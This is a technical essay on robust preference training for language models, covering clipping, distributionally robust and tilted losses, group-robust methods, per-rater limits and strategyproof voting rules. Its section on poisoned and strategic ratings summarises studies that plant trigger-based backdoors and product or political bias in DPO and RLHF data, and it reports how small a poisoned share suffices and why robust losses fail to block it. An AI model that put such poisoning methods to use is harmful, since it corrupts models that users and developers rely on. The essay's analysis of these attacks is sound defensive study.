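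The clipping experiments support the idea that limiting the influence of badly fitting examples can stop a model from learning about a recognisable group. An 8 looks different from a 2, so a good classifier can get both right. But if two users send the same prompt and want opposite replies, no single answer satisfies both, and better training can't remove the conflict. The experiments are therefore relevant to users who write "don't sugar-coat it", but much less relevant to users who want bluntness without saying so.

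The trade-off also differs between private training and ordinary preference training. Zhao and colleagues note that a smaller limit can improve accuracy when noise is the main source of error, because private training scales the noise to the limit. Ordinary preference training adds no such noise, so a limit helps only if it reduces the influence of bad ratings. Developers of language models also usually clip the average gradient of a whole batch, which shortens the step without changing its direction.

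### Does the trained model change?

The model may also learn a group's preference from data other than the discounted ratings. The same raters may have favored directness on prompts where most people agreed with them, such as requests to fix a piece of code. The model was also trained on plenty of blunt advice before preference training and can usually produce some on request. In such cases the group loses influence over the default reply but can still get what it wants by asking. The loss is greater when users can't easily put their preference into words or don't know that another kind of answer exists.

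Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, provide evidence on how much the handling of dissent changes a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and on average those raters differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on versions of the toxicity ratings that treated disagreement differently. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

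| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that suppressing minority views weakens alignment.

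The experiment shows that these choices matter, but the reason is less clear. Full agreement was rare, so the version that required it contained only about 260 responses, and its poor result may be due to a lack of data. Averaging and using one rater both leave one rating per response, yet averaging did much better, so the amount of data can't explain everything. Averaging keeps some of the minority's influence, but it also cancels random errors, and the experiment doesn't separate these two benefits. The loss was the same throughout, so the study is evidence about discarding ratings before training, not about redescending losses.

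Lower toxicity does not show that the model served the dissenters better. If they had found the responses harmless, giving their preferences more weight could have made the model more toxic by the judge's standard.

Ali and colleagues also varied which group supplied the ratings while keeping the number of ratings equal. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. These effects are small compared with those in the table but appeared consistently across the seven models.

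They also fit the survey, in which men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservative and Black participants had found the original responses more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, respectively, so training on their ratings should change the models less. Agreement within each group was only modest, so no group had a single view for a model to learn.

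### Which preferences deserve weight

Suppose a loss really does remove a group's preference from the model. Whether the group has a complaint depends on what it wanted.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should deliberately exclude some sincere preferences, including popular ones. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, as well as surveys in which majorities reject same-sex relationships. A model that faithfully reproduced every population's views would, in their words, give bias "a menu". They propose that developers train for competence within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override.

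Above this floor they allow a lot of variation. A preference deserves accommodation if no outside standard shows one side to be right and serving it doesn't breach the floor. One of their examples is direct versus indirect communication, so even on this view the raters who want blunt advice have a claim to be heard. The rater who preferred the reply about women being naturally nervous speakers has no such claim, if we accept that the generalisation is false.

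Pluralists worry more that a majority's preference can hide other acceptable answers. Chua and colleagues point out that a single score per response can't distinguish an unacceptable answer from an acceptable one that came second. They object that standard training drops both kinds without anyone having judged which is which, though they don't claim that every losing answer is valid.

Both sides accept that some responses should be excluded. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralist proposals also exclude hateful or unreasonable responses, and they want developers to state such limits openly instead of treating them as temporary exceptions to following preferences. The two sides disagree mainly about where the limits lie and who may set them.

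One objection to the floor is that developers would be overriding people's actual values without a democratic mandate. Kazeev and Phan reply that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company paid. Another objection is that the floor comes from a particular, largely Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but argue that its standards depend on something other than opinion; accuracy, for instance, depends on the facts.

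This reply works better for accuracy than for some of Kazeev and Phan's own examples. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring advice to be lawful doesn't rule out recommending it there. Evidence that it harms children can be a reason to call the advice incompetent, but only once someone has decided to judge the advice by the child's welfare. Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing a contested goal is a value judgement. In such cases, the floor needs further moral premises, which developers should state too.

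### Excluding a view through the loss

Even if a preference deserves exclusion, a redescending loss is a poor way to exclude it. The loss depends only on the margin, which measures how far a rating departs from the model, regardless of what the preference is. A prejudiced choice and a harmless request for blunt advice influence training equally if their margins are equal.

The exclusion is also hard to predict or challenge. A rating may strongly influence the model early in training and barely affect it later, depending on the starting model and the other ratings in the data. Setting γ to 2 doesn't reveal which opinions will lose influence, and the developer who chose that value probably doesn't know.

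Papers on robust training often present this decision as a matter of data quality. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists human subjectivity as a source of noise, alongside irrational and inconsistent behaviour. *PORT* (2026) argues for robust methods using an estimate that 20–40% of the annotations in commonly used datasets contain errors. If some of those "errors" are sincere disagreements, correcting them means deciding whose views count.

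The best argument for using the loss to limit influence is that developers don't have to judge opinions one by one, because the same formula applies to everyone. This is better than having a developer quietly remove ratings they dislike. But a formula based on margins favours views that are already common in the data, so it doesn't treat all groups equally even though it applies the same rule to all content.

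Developers can instead exclude ratings by a written rule before training. For example, a rule could exclude all pairs in which both responses comply with a harmful request, whatever their margin. Outsiders could read the rule and dispute it. Human reviewers or a classifier would still have to apply it, and both make mistakes, but people could inspect the excluded pairs and restore any removed by mistake.

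Researchers can test for carelessness directly. Ali and colleagues (2025) removed about a quarter of their recruits before training, according to the extended version of their paper. Some had failed questions that told them which answer to select, and others had finished in under five minutes. Neither check penalised anyone for disagreeing with other participants. A third check, which removed people who gave the same rating on all five qualities, is riskier because someone who chose "neutral" every time may have been clicking without reading or may have had no strong view.

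## Losses that give poorly served people more weight

A high loss may mean that a rating is a mistake, and redescending losses lower its influence for that reason. It may also mean that the model serves the rater badly, which would be a reason to raise the rating's influence. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raises it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. DRO minimises the highest average that anyone could produce by reweighting the data within a set limit:

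minimise over models: the maximum, over permitted weights q, of the sum of qᵢ × lossᵢ

We can picture an opponent who moves weight onto the examples with the highest losses. A model that does well against this opponent must fit every sizeable part of the data reasonably well.

### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed DRO to protect groups that a developer can't identify. In speech recognition, one of the paper's examples, a low average error can hide a high error for people with minority accents, because these speakers contribute little to the average. If poor results drive them away, the next version of the model trains on even less of their speech.

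They show how this can happen when a program estimates a single number. Two equally large groups sit at −1 and 1, and the program uses the squared loss. An estimate of 0 treats the groups equally, but it isn't stable if people leave more often when their loss is higher. Any small imbalance moves the estimate towards the larger group, which drives out more of the smaller one, and the only other places the estimate can settle are −1 and 1. Under the absolute loss, the estimate jumps to the larger group immediately, as the median did with the 60/40 camps.

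DRO can protect a group without knowing who belongs to it because one of the possible reweightings counts only that group. If the group makes up a share α of the data, multiplying its members' weights by 1/α and setting everyone else's to zero makes the average loss equal to the group's own loss. If the limit on reweighting permits this, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the group's loss, so lowering the worst-case loss also lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group of that size or larger.

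Hashimoto and colleagues set the limit with the chi-square divergence, which for n examples with weights qᵢ is the average of (nqᵢ − 1)². Shifting all the weight to one group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data gives a divergence of at most 1/α − 1, or 9 when α is a tenth. They use a limit of (1/α − 1)², or 81, which is safe for any minority but more cautious than necessary. The worst-case weights are zero for examples with losses below some threshold, and proportional to how far the loss exceeds the threshold for the rest.

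The researchers tested this on autocomplete for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share of each dialect, and had 1,000 crowdworkers use the resulting systems to copy out tweets. They then used the workers' answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median user satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the majority dialect. The workers were assigned a dialect to copy, so the study didn't measure how each dialect's own speakers would have reacted.

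### Both policies on one scale

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study a formula that can either raise or lower the weight of high-loss examples:

tilted risk = (1/t) × log[average of e^(t × loss)]

The number t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, the tilted risk approaches the average loss. As t grows, the tilted risk approaches the highest loss in the data, and as t becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest.

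To find the weights, differentiate the formula. The exponent contributes a factor of t, which cancels the 1/t in front, and what remains is a weighted sum of the examples' gradients with weights

wᵢ = e^(t × lossᵢ) / [sum over j of e^(t × lossⱼ)]

Suppose nine preference pairs each have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 3. At a tilt of 1, the tenth pair's numerator is e³, or 20.1, and the other nine numerators add up to 9e^0.1, or 9.9. The tenth pair therefore gets about 67% of the weight.

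| Tilt | Weight of the tenth pair | Tilted risk |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03% | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.6% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.39 |
| +1 | 67% | 1.10 |
| +2 | 97% | 1.86 |

These weights multiply each pair's existing pull. Under the standard loss, which has no tilt, the tenth pair's pull is 0.95 and the others' are 0.095 each, so the tenth pulls slightly harder than the other nine combined. A tilt of +1 makes the tenth pair pull 20 times as hard as the other nine combined, while at −1 their combined pull is 16 times that of the tenth.

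A positive tilt is a form of DRO. Li and colleagues show that the tilted risk then equals

maximum over weights q of: sum of qᵢ × lossᵢ − (1/t) × KL(q, equal weights)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The opponent may choose any weights but pays a price for departing from equal ones, and a larger tilt makes that price lower. With a negative tilt, the same algebra turns the maximum into a minimum. The opponent becomes a helper who moves weight onto the examples that already fit best.

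Tilting also changes the tail of the loss. The standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), has a tilt of 0. At a tilt of 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so training minimises the average of 1 + e^(−m), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. At a tilt of −1, training maximises the average of σ(m), which is equivalent to minimising the average sigmoid loss.

### What a tilt does to a divided vote

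Suppose a share p of raters prefers the gentle reply to the panicking presenter and training can set the scores freely. For any tilt above −1, setting the slope of the tilted risk to zero gives

best margin = log[p / (1 − p)] / (1 + t)

With 80 raters in favour of the gentle reply and 20 against, the fitted probabilities are:

| Tilt | Probability given to the gentle reply |
|---|---|
| −1 or below | 100% |
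| −0.5 | 94% |
| 0 | 80% |
| +1 | 67% |
| +4 | 57% |
| no limit | 50% |

Only a tilt of zero reproduces the vote. A positive tilt gives the minority more weight than its share of the vote, but at any finite tilt the majority's choice still scores higher. When the scores shape a policy with β = 0.1, a tilt of 1 multiplies the odds of the gentle reply by 2^10, or about 1,000. A tilt of zero multiplies them by about a million, but the user who wants bluntness would hardly notice the difference, because the gentle reply is heavily favored in both cases.

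A positive tilt helps much more if the model can recognise the minority. If users who write "don't sugar-coat it" want blunt replies and the model hasn't learned this yet, their pairs have high losses and get extra weight until it does. A redescending loss gives those pairs less weight, and could leave them stuck at very negative margins. The autocomplete experiment is another example, since the two dialects use different words and one model can learn to complete both.

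### Two meanings of "robust"

Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO to handle wrongly ranked pairs and named it after distributionally robust optimization. Its loss, −β′ log[average of σ(m)^(1/β′)], is the tilted risk with t = −1/β′, because σ(m) equals e^(−loss). At the default of β′ = 1, t is −1. Because t is negative, Dr. DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight, although the paper describes it as optimising against "worst-case pairwise scenarios".

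The reversal happens because Wu and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss, so their weights minimise the loss. In their example of two pairs, the new weights raise the total log-likelihood from −1.1 to −0.2, whereas a worst-case reweighting would lower it.

KLDPO, from Xu, Vemuri and colleagues' *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), does guard against the worst case. It weights each pair in proportion to e^(loss/τ), a tilt of +1/τ. In Wu and colleagues' example, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and the flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. With β′ and τ both set to 1, Dr. DPO gives the flipped pair 29% of the weight and KLDPO gives it 71%.

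Their other method, WDPO, lets the imaginary opponent alter the data points instead of reweighting them, up to a limit on the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far the data has to move. Solving this exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers approximate it by adding a penalty for losses that change sharply when the input changes slightly.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the confusion over the word "robust" to the order of events. In robust statistics, something has corrupted the data before the analyst sees them. The analyst tries to undo the damage and can be optimistic, looking for a model and a plausible clean version of the data that fit each other well. In DRO, the training data are sound but the world may change after the analyst has chosen a model, so the analyst prepares for the least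 favourable change.

Differences in label noise may explain how methods with opposite weights can both beat DPO. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, which contain human errors and disagreements. Dr. DPO predicted 66.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 63.6% for DPO. When the researchers flipped 40% of the training labels, the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%. Xu and colleagues instead took their leaderboard preferences from a reward model. They generated ten responses per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, which left few labels that could contradict the reward model. With such consistent labels, a high loss usually marks something the model has yet to learn.

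On an 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but a multistep reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks don't measure whether any group of users is better off. In an experiment that comes closer, the researchers trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable. But a single blended reward produced all the training preferences, so the experiment tested a change of goal rather than a conflict between people.

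Protection against the worst case also comes with a weaker statistical guarantee. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error of the fitted parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4) for their methods and n^(−1/2) for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. They leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, attribute the difference between distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and robust statistics to what each assumes about uncorrupted data. DRO usually assumes nothing, so it gives no grounds for treating an unusual data point as corrupted. Robust statistics assumes a family of distributions, such as normal distributions, under which some points are implausible. They argue that DRO no longer tends to emphasise high-loss points once it includes such an assumption.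 In noise-robust preference training, the corresponding assumption is that there is a single hidden reward.

### Errors also gain weight

A positive tilt also amplifies mistakes and poisoned ratings. If the tenth pair in the example is a misclick, a tilt of 1 gives it two thirds of the weight. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem themselves, writing that "high loss groups created by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group". They left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers.

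In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured the damage on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. They compared ordinary training with two versions of DRO. One used the chi-square limit, and the other minimised the average loss over the worst-fitting share of the data, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Both versions were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy jumped from one round to the next.

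The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but both versions of DRO got much worse.

The flips are good evidence that DRO amplifies errors. The removal is harder to interpret, because a high loss doesn't make a record wrong. Some people don't reoffend even though everything in their file suggests they will. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not separate outliers from other examples perfectly, and it removed a fifth of the data.

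### Discarding the extremes first

Their remedy, DORO, sorts each batch by loss, discards a small share ε with the highest losses, and applies DRO to the rest. Examples with low losses get little or no weight. The weight rises with the loss, then drops to zero for the most extreme losses, much like the influence function of Tukey's biweight.

This table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group on three datasets:

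| Task | Average loss | CVaR | CVaR after discarding extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Hair colour in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Toxic online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The improvement on photographs is large, but results were worse for everyone else, and average accuracy fell from 95.0% with ordinary training to 82.8% with CVaR. On COMPAS, the differences are all below one percentage point.

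DORO works only if erroneous examples have higher losses than examples from the people it is meant to protect. In one comparison on the photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group was highest when DORO discarded 0.5% of the data. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so DORO would have removed more than half of that group if its examples had the highest losses. The results suggest that this didn't happen, but a developer without group labels couldn't have checked.

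Zhai and colleagues used such labels to choose each model's settings and final version, based on accuracy for the worst-served group in a validation set. None of the strategies they tried for choosing without labels was satisfactory. DORO can train without group labels, but its reported results depend on them.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, handle both problems with a proven guarantee. They assume that an adversary has replaced a share ε of the training data and that the data distribution will later shift by a limited Wasserstein distance. For certain models, protecting against the shift amounts to penalising large weights, so the problem becomes an ordinary minimisation. The method then replaces the averages that this minimisation needs with estimates that resist outliers. The remaining error grows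 in proportion to √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles it. A reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features and uses the logistic loss has the required form, but a language model trained end to end does not.

### Different tilts within and between groups

A developer who knows the groups can combine the two policies. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) apply the formula twice in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, an earlier version of their work on tilting. They first calculate a tilted risk within each group, using a negative tilt to discount isolated errors. They then combine the groups' risks with a positive tilt, which gives a badly served group more weight.

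Suppose a majority group supplies 90 pairs, of which 81 fit well, with a loss of 0.1, and 9 are misclicks with a loss of 3. A minority supplies 10 pairs, each with a loss of 1.5. The weights are then:

| Method | Majority, well-fitting | Majority, misclicks | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Tilt of +1 on every pair | 28% | 57% | 14% |
| Tilt of −1 on every pair | 96% | 0.6% | 3% |
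| −1 within groups, +1 between them | 71% | 0.4% | 29% |

A positive tilt on individual pairs increases the weight of the misclicks far more than that of the minority, and a negative tilt removes most of the minority's weight along with that of the misclicks. Only the last method reduces the weight of the misclicks and increases the minority's. It works because the misclicks are a small part of a group that otherwise fits well, while the minority's losses are high throughout.

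Li and colleagues tested this on an HIV-1 dataset in which one class was 20 times rarer than the other. They also made a version in which they randomly reshuffled the labels of 30% of the samples. Accuracy on the rare class was:

| Method | Original labels | 30% reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 50.3% | 24.0% |
| A distributionally robust method | 62.2% | 5.1% |
| Focal loss, which emphasises hard examples | 80.6% | 56.5% |
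| Two-level tilt | 83.6% | 77.8% |

The distributionally robust method did better than the average loss when the labels were clean but far worse when they were noisy. The two-level tilt lost only about 6 percentage points. Its groups were the classes, so the developer already knew which minority needed protection.

The outcome also depends on the level at which a developer applies the negative tilt. In another experiment, the researchers simulated 100 image annotators, of whom 20 were always right and 80 chose labels at random. Applying the negative tilt to each annotator's labels as a group removed the effect of the random annotators and reached 82.5% accuracy, about as high as training on only the correct labels.

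In preference data, the same setting could take away a person's influence. Suppose the model strongly favours the gentle reply on every prompt. A rater who clicks at random contradicts it half the time, and so does a rater who sincerely prefers bluntness on half the topics. Their average losses are the same, so a negative tilt on raters discounts them equally. A negative tilt within each rater's own choices would be safer, because it would discount that rater's worst-fitting choices without lowering the rater's total weight. But if a sincere rater mostly agrees with the model, this tilt would discount her few disagreements.

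### Training for the worst-off group

Two preference-training methods from 2024 are based on groups. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, calculates a separate DPO loss for each group's dataset and trains against the least favourable weighting of these losses. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation and then looks for a policy that maximises the lowest group reward. Xu and colleagues contrast both with their own methods, which treat the data as a single pool.

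In the panicking presenter example, suppose the groups are the 80% of raters who want gentleness and the 20% who want bluntness, and the prompt doesn't show who is asking. DPO gives the gentle reply a probability of 80%, so the gentle group has a loss of 0.22 and the blunt group has a loss of 1.61. Minimising the higher of the two losses instead gives the gentle reply a probability of 50% and both groups a loss of 0.69. The result would be the same if the blunt group were only 1% of raters.

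A probability of 50% means a margin of zero, and under DPO a margin of zero leaves the odds between the two replies as they were before preference training. Fully protecting both sides of a hidden conflict therefore has the same effect as not training on the question. If the model can tell which group a user belongs to, it can give each group the reply that group prefers, and both groups' losses can approach zero.

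The group with the highest loss may also be one whose loss no model can reduce. If a group's raters click at random, its loss can't fall below 0.69, and the objective then doesn't reward lowering any other group's loss below 0.69. A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, but would need enough ratings to estimate that minimum.

Max-min training on rewards does better when a good compromise exists. Suppose a third reply is calm but direct, and the groups value the replies as follows:

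| Reply | Group wanting gentleness (80%) | Group wanting bluntness (20%) | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Blunt | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Calm but direct | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Maximising the average selects the gentle reply, which gives the minority nothing. Max-min selects the calm but direct one, which leaves the majority 0.3 worse off and the minority 0.7 better off.

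However, this choice depends on the level of each group's rewards, and comparisons show only the gaps between them. Adding 1 to all of the second group's rewards would fit the data equally well. The gentle reply would then be worth 1 to both groups, the calm but direct one would be worth 0.7 to the first group and 1.7 to the second, and max-min would select the gentle reply. Before training for the worst-off group, a developer has to decide when two groups count as equally well off, for example by setting each group's average reward under the reference policy to zero. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a related debate about John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, which critics consider too averse to risk.

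Both methods also require people to be sorted into groups. Ramesh and colleagues' method starts from datasets already divided by group. Chakraborty and colleagues' method can infer the groups by alternating between assigning ratings to groups and refitting each group's reward function, but single anonymous ratings provide little information for doing this.

Group labels help only if preferences differ between the groups. Suppose a developer divides raters by age, and people who like blunt advice make up a fifth of every age group. Each group then has the same loss, so training for the worst-off group gives the same model as ordinary DPO and serves the people who like blunt advice no better.

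## Poisoned and strategic ratings

Giving extra weight to people the model serves badly also rewards anyone who pretends to be one of them. A company may want a model to recommend its products, and a campaigner may want it to take a side. Both have more reason than an ordinary user to submit many ratings, so without some limit on influence, a few determined people can outweigh many who rate only once.

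Suppose 100 people compare the two replies to the panicking presenter once each, and 80 of them prefer the gentle one. Another person then submits 1,000 ratings in favour of the blunt reply. Under the logistic loss, the fitted probability of the gentle reply falls from 80% to 7%. If that person had backed the gentle reply instead, the blunt reply's share would have fallen from 20% to less than 2%. Small groups supply few ratings, so their preferences are the easiest to outweigh, and they need a limit on any one person's influence at least as much as the majority does.

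### How small a share is enough

Many published experiments plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this on models trained with DPO on 42,537 preference pairs. When they chose pairs for their influence, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, gave Llama 2 7B a harmfulness score of 3.42 out of 5 from GPT-4. With random pairs, they had to poison 4% to reach 3.43. Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even with influential pairs, the researchers had to poison 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning a random 50%.

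Models also differ greatly in their vulnerability to poisoning. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of the preference pairs to make 22 models mention a company or a political subject when a trigger was present. On average, mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. The effect grew roughly exponentially with the share of poisoned pairs. For Llama-3-8B and one brand name, each additional percentage point of poisoned pairs made mentions about four times as frequent.

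Poisoned labels can also damage reward models. In *SAFER* (2025), flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the labels made reward models worse at judging safety but not at judging ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only the chat scores would have missed the damage.

The number of poisoned ratings can also matter more than their share. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what one ordinary user could do with prompts and votes alone. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings about fake financial news with 10,000 normal ones, the model chose the false claim in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% without the poisoned ratings. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, and adding more normal ones did little to reduce it. The researchers suggest that this is because normal feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract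 the poisoned ratings.

The effect was much weaker when the model gave open-ended answers. On fake news and an invented animal, its answers usually reflected its earlier training. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of these answers contained the planted content. Insecure programming was easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of the solutions.

Some theoretical work points the other way. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses an attacker who adds preference pairs to force the trained model close to a chosen target policy. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), that analysis shows the attacker may need many pairs. The two sets of findings are compatible because changing a model's overall behaviour is a much bigger task than changing its response to one phrase or subject.

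### Why a flatter tail offers little protection

A redescending loss discounts ratings that contradict the model, so it no longer discounts a poisoned rating once the model has learned to agree with it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset. Both models tested learned to favour the attacker's response on nearly all of these pairs, although the preference carried over only partly to new prompts. Nearly all the poisoned pairs therefore ended training with positive margins, outside the tail of the loss. A filter that discards the pairs with the highest losses, as DORO does, would probably have kept most of them at that point.

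Triggers make this easy. If no honest prompt contains the phrase, no honest rating opposes what the model learns about it.

Fu and colleagues compared five losses in an attack on Llama-2-7B. IPO's squared loss, whose gradient has no upper limit, resisted best, with an attack success score of 22.7. The other four scored between 27.6 and 30.0, including robust DPO at 28.6, despite its correction for flipped labels. Fu and colleagues think IPO did better partly because it overfits less. Its drawback was that it changed the model's behaviour more on prompts without the trigger.

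Unlike those five losses, the one in Hillel and colleagues' main experiments redescends. They used KTO, a method that trains on single responses marked good or bad, and the loss they give for it has the shape of the sigmoid loss. In multiple-choice tests about the invented animal, KTO raised the rate of false answers from 5% to as much as 65%. They report only about 11% for DPO on the same data. The two methods differ in more than their tails, so this doesn't prove that redescending losses are more vulnerable, but KTO's redescending loss clearly didn't stop the attack.

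### One limit per rating, another per person

A limit on each rating restricts how hard a single preference pair can pull. A limit on each person restricts the combined effect of everything they submit. The logistic loss limits the pull of each rating, but it still gives way to the person with 1,000 ratings. This table shows the fitted probability of the gentle reply before and after that person joins:

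| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, every rating counts equally | 80% | 7% |
| Sigmoid loss, every rating counts equally | 100% | 0% |
| Logistic loss, every person counts equally | 80% | 79% |

The sigmoid loss does worst because it follows the majority of ratings. Of the 1,100 ratings, 1,020 now favour the blunt reply, so the 80 people who prefer the gentle reply have become the outliers.

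In the last row, the program divides each person's weight equally among their ratings, so the person with 1,000 ratings has as much influence as someone with one. The twenty original dissenters keep their full weight because the rule ignores which reply a person chose. A limit per person therefore need not discount anyone for being unusual.

A developer could cap the total pull of each person's ratings. At a margin of 1.39, however, a dissenting rating pulls four times as hard as one from the majority, so a low cap would affect dissenters first. Giving each person equal weight avoids this, but a conscientious rater who judges 500 pairs then has no more say than someone who judges one. A compromise would let a person's weight grow with the number of ratings, up to a ceiling.

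All of these rules require the dataset to record who gave each rating, and each person to have only one account. Someone with 1,000 accounts could get around the limit completely by submitting one rating from each. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

A ranking can be unstable even when each vote has limited influence. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people vote between two models' answers, and it ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes, which is one or two votes in a dataset of 50,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and a tiny change in scores is enough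 to swap two models that are almost tied. A limit per person would not help, since two different people could have cast those votes. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were much more stable.

### What one voter can gain by lying

Voting theorists also study whether people have a reason to report their preferences honestly. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misreporting.

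The mean is highly vulnerable to exaggerated ratings. In the example with 60 people at 0 and 40 at 1, a newcomer who wants 0.9 can report 50.9 and raise the mean from 0.4 to 0.9. If the form accepted only numbers from 0 to 1, the newcomer could raise the mean only to 0.406, but the weights inside a reward model have no such maximum. The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, because an answer of 50.9 counts the same as any other answer above the median.

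Preferences about a model have more than one dimension. If people care about how blunt and how long its replies are, for example, we can picture each person's ideal as a point on a plane. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideal. Each person pulls it towards their own ideal with a force of exactly 1, however far away they are, and it settles where the forces cancel. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe this as "one voter, one vote with a unit force". No colluding minority can move the geometric median to an arbitrary place.

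Raters can still gain by lying, because they control the direction of their force. Suppose the current result is 3 units from a rater's ideal on bluntness and 4 on length. An honest report pulls with a force of 0.6 on bluntness and 0.8 on length. If she cares mostly about bluntness, she can claim to be satisfied with the length and put her whole force into bluntness.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on such gains holds in every situation, even for people who care about all dimensions equally. The worst cases require a voter's ideal to be in a very particular place, so they expect strong incentives to lie to be unusual in practice. For large electorates whose opinions follow a smooth distribution, they prove that the gain is very likely to stay within a bound. The bound depends on Λ, which compares the direction in which the other voters' resistance grows fastest with the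 one in which it grows slowest. The limit on the relative gain is at least

(1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1

When resistance grows equally in all directions, Λ is 1 and voters gain nothing by lying. At Λ = 4 the formula gives 25%, so an honest voter could end up 25% further from their ideal than if they had lied. At Λ = 100 it gives 405%.

The geometric median is therefore nearly strategyproof only when opinion isn't strongly polarised. Polarisation stretches people's ideals along one line, which raises Λ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle, because people who lie often gain most by reporting a position closer to that line. If many people do this, opinion appears more polarised and the incentive to lie grows. They propose weakening everyone's force along the polarised dimension, but leave open how to calculate the right adjustment.

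Taking the median of each dimension separately would be strategyproof for individuals, but it can produce a result nobody would choose. If three people each want to spend the whole budget on a different project, the separate medians allocate nothing to any project, while the geometric median gives each one a third of the budget.

### A limit that holds in a split electorate

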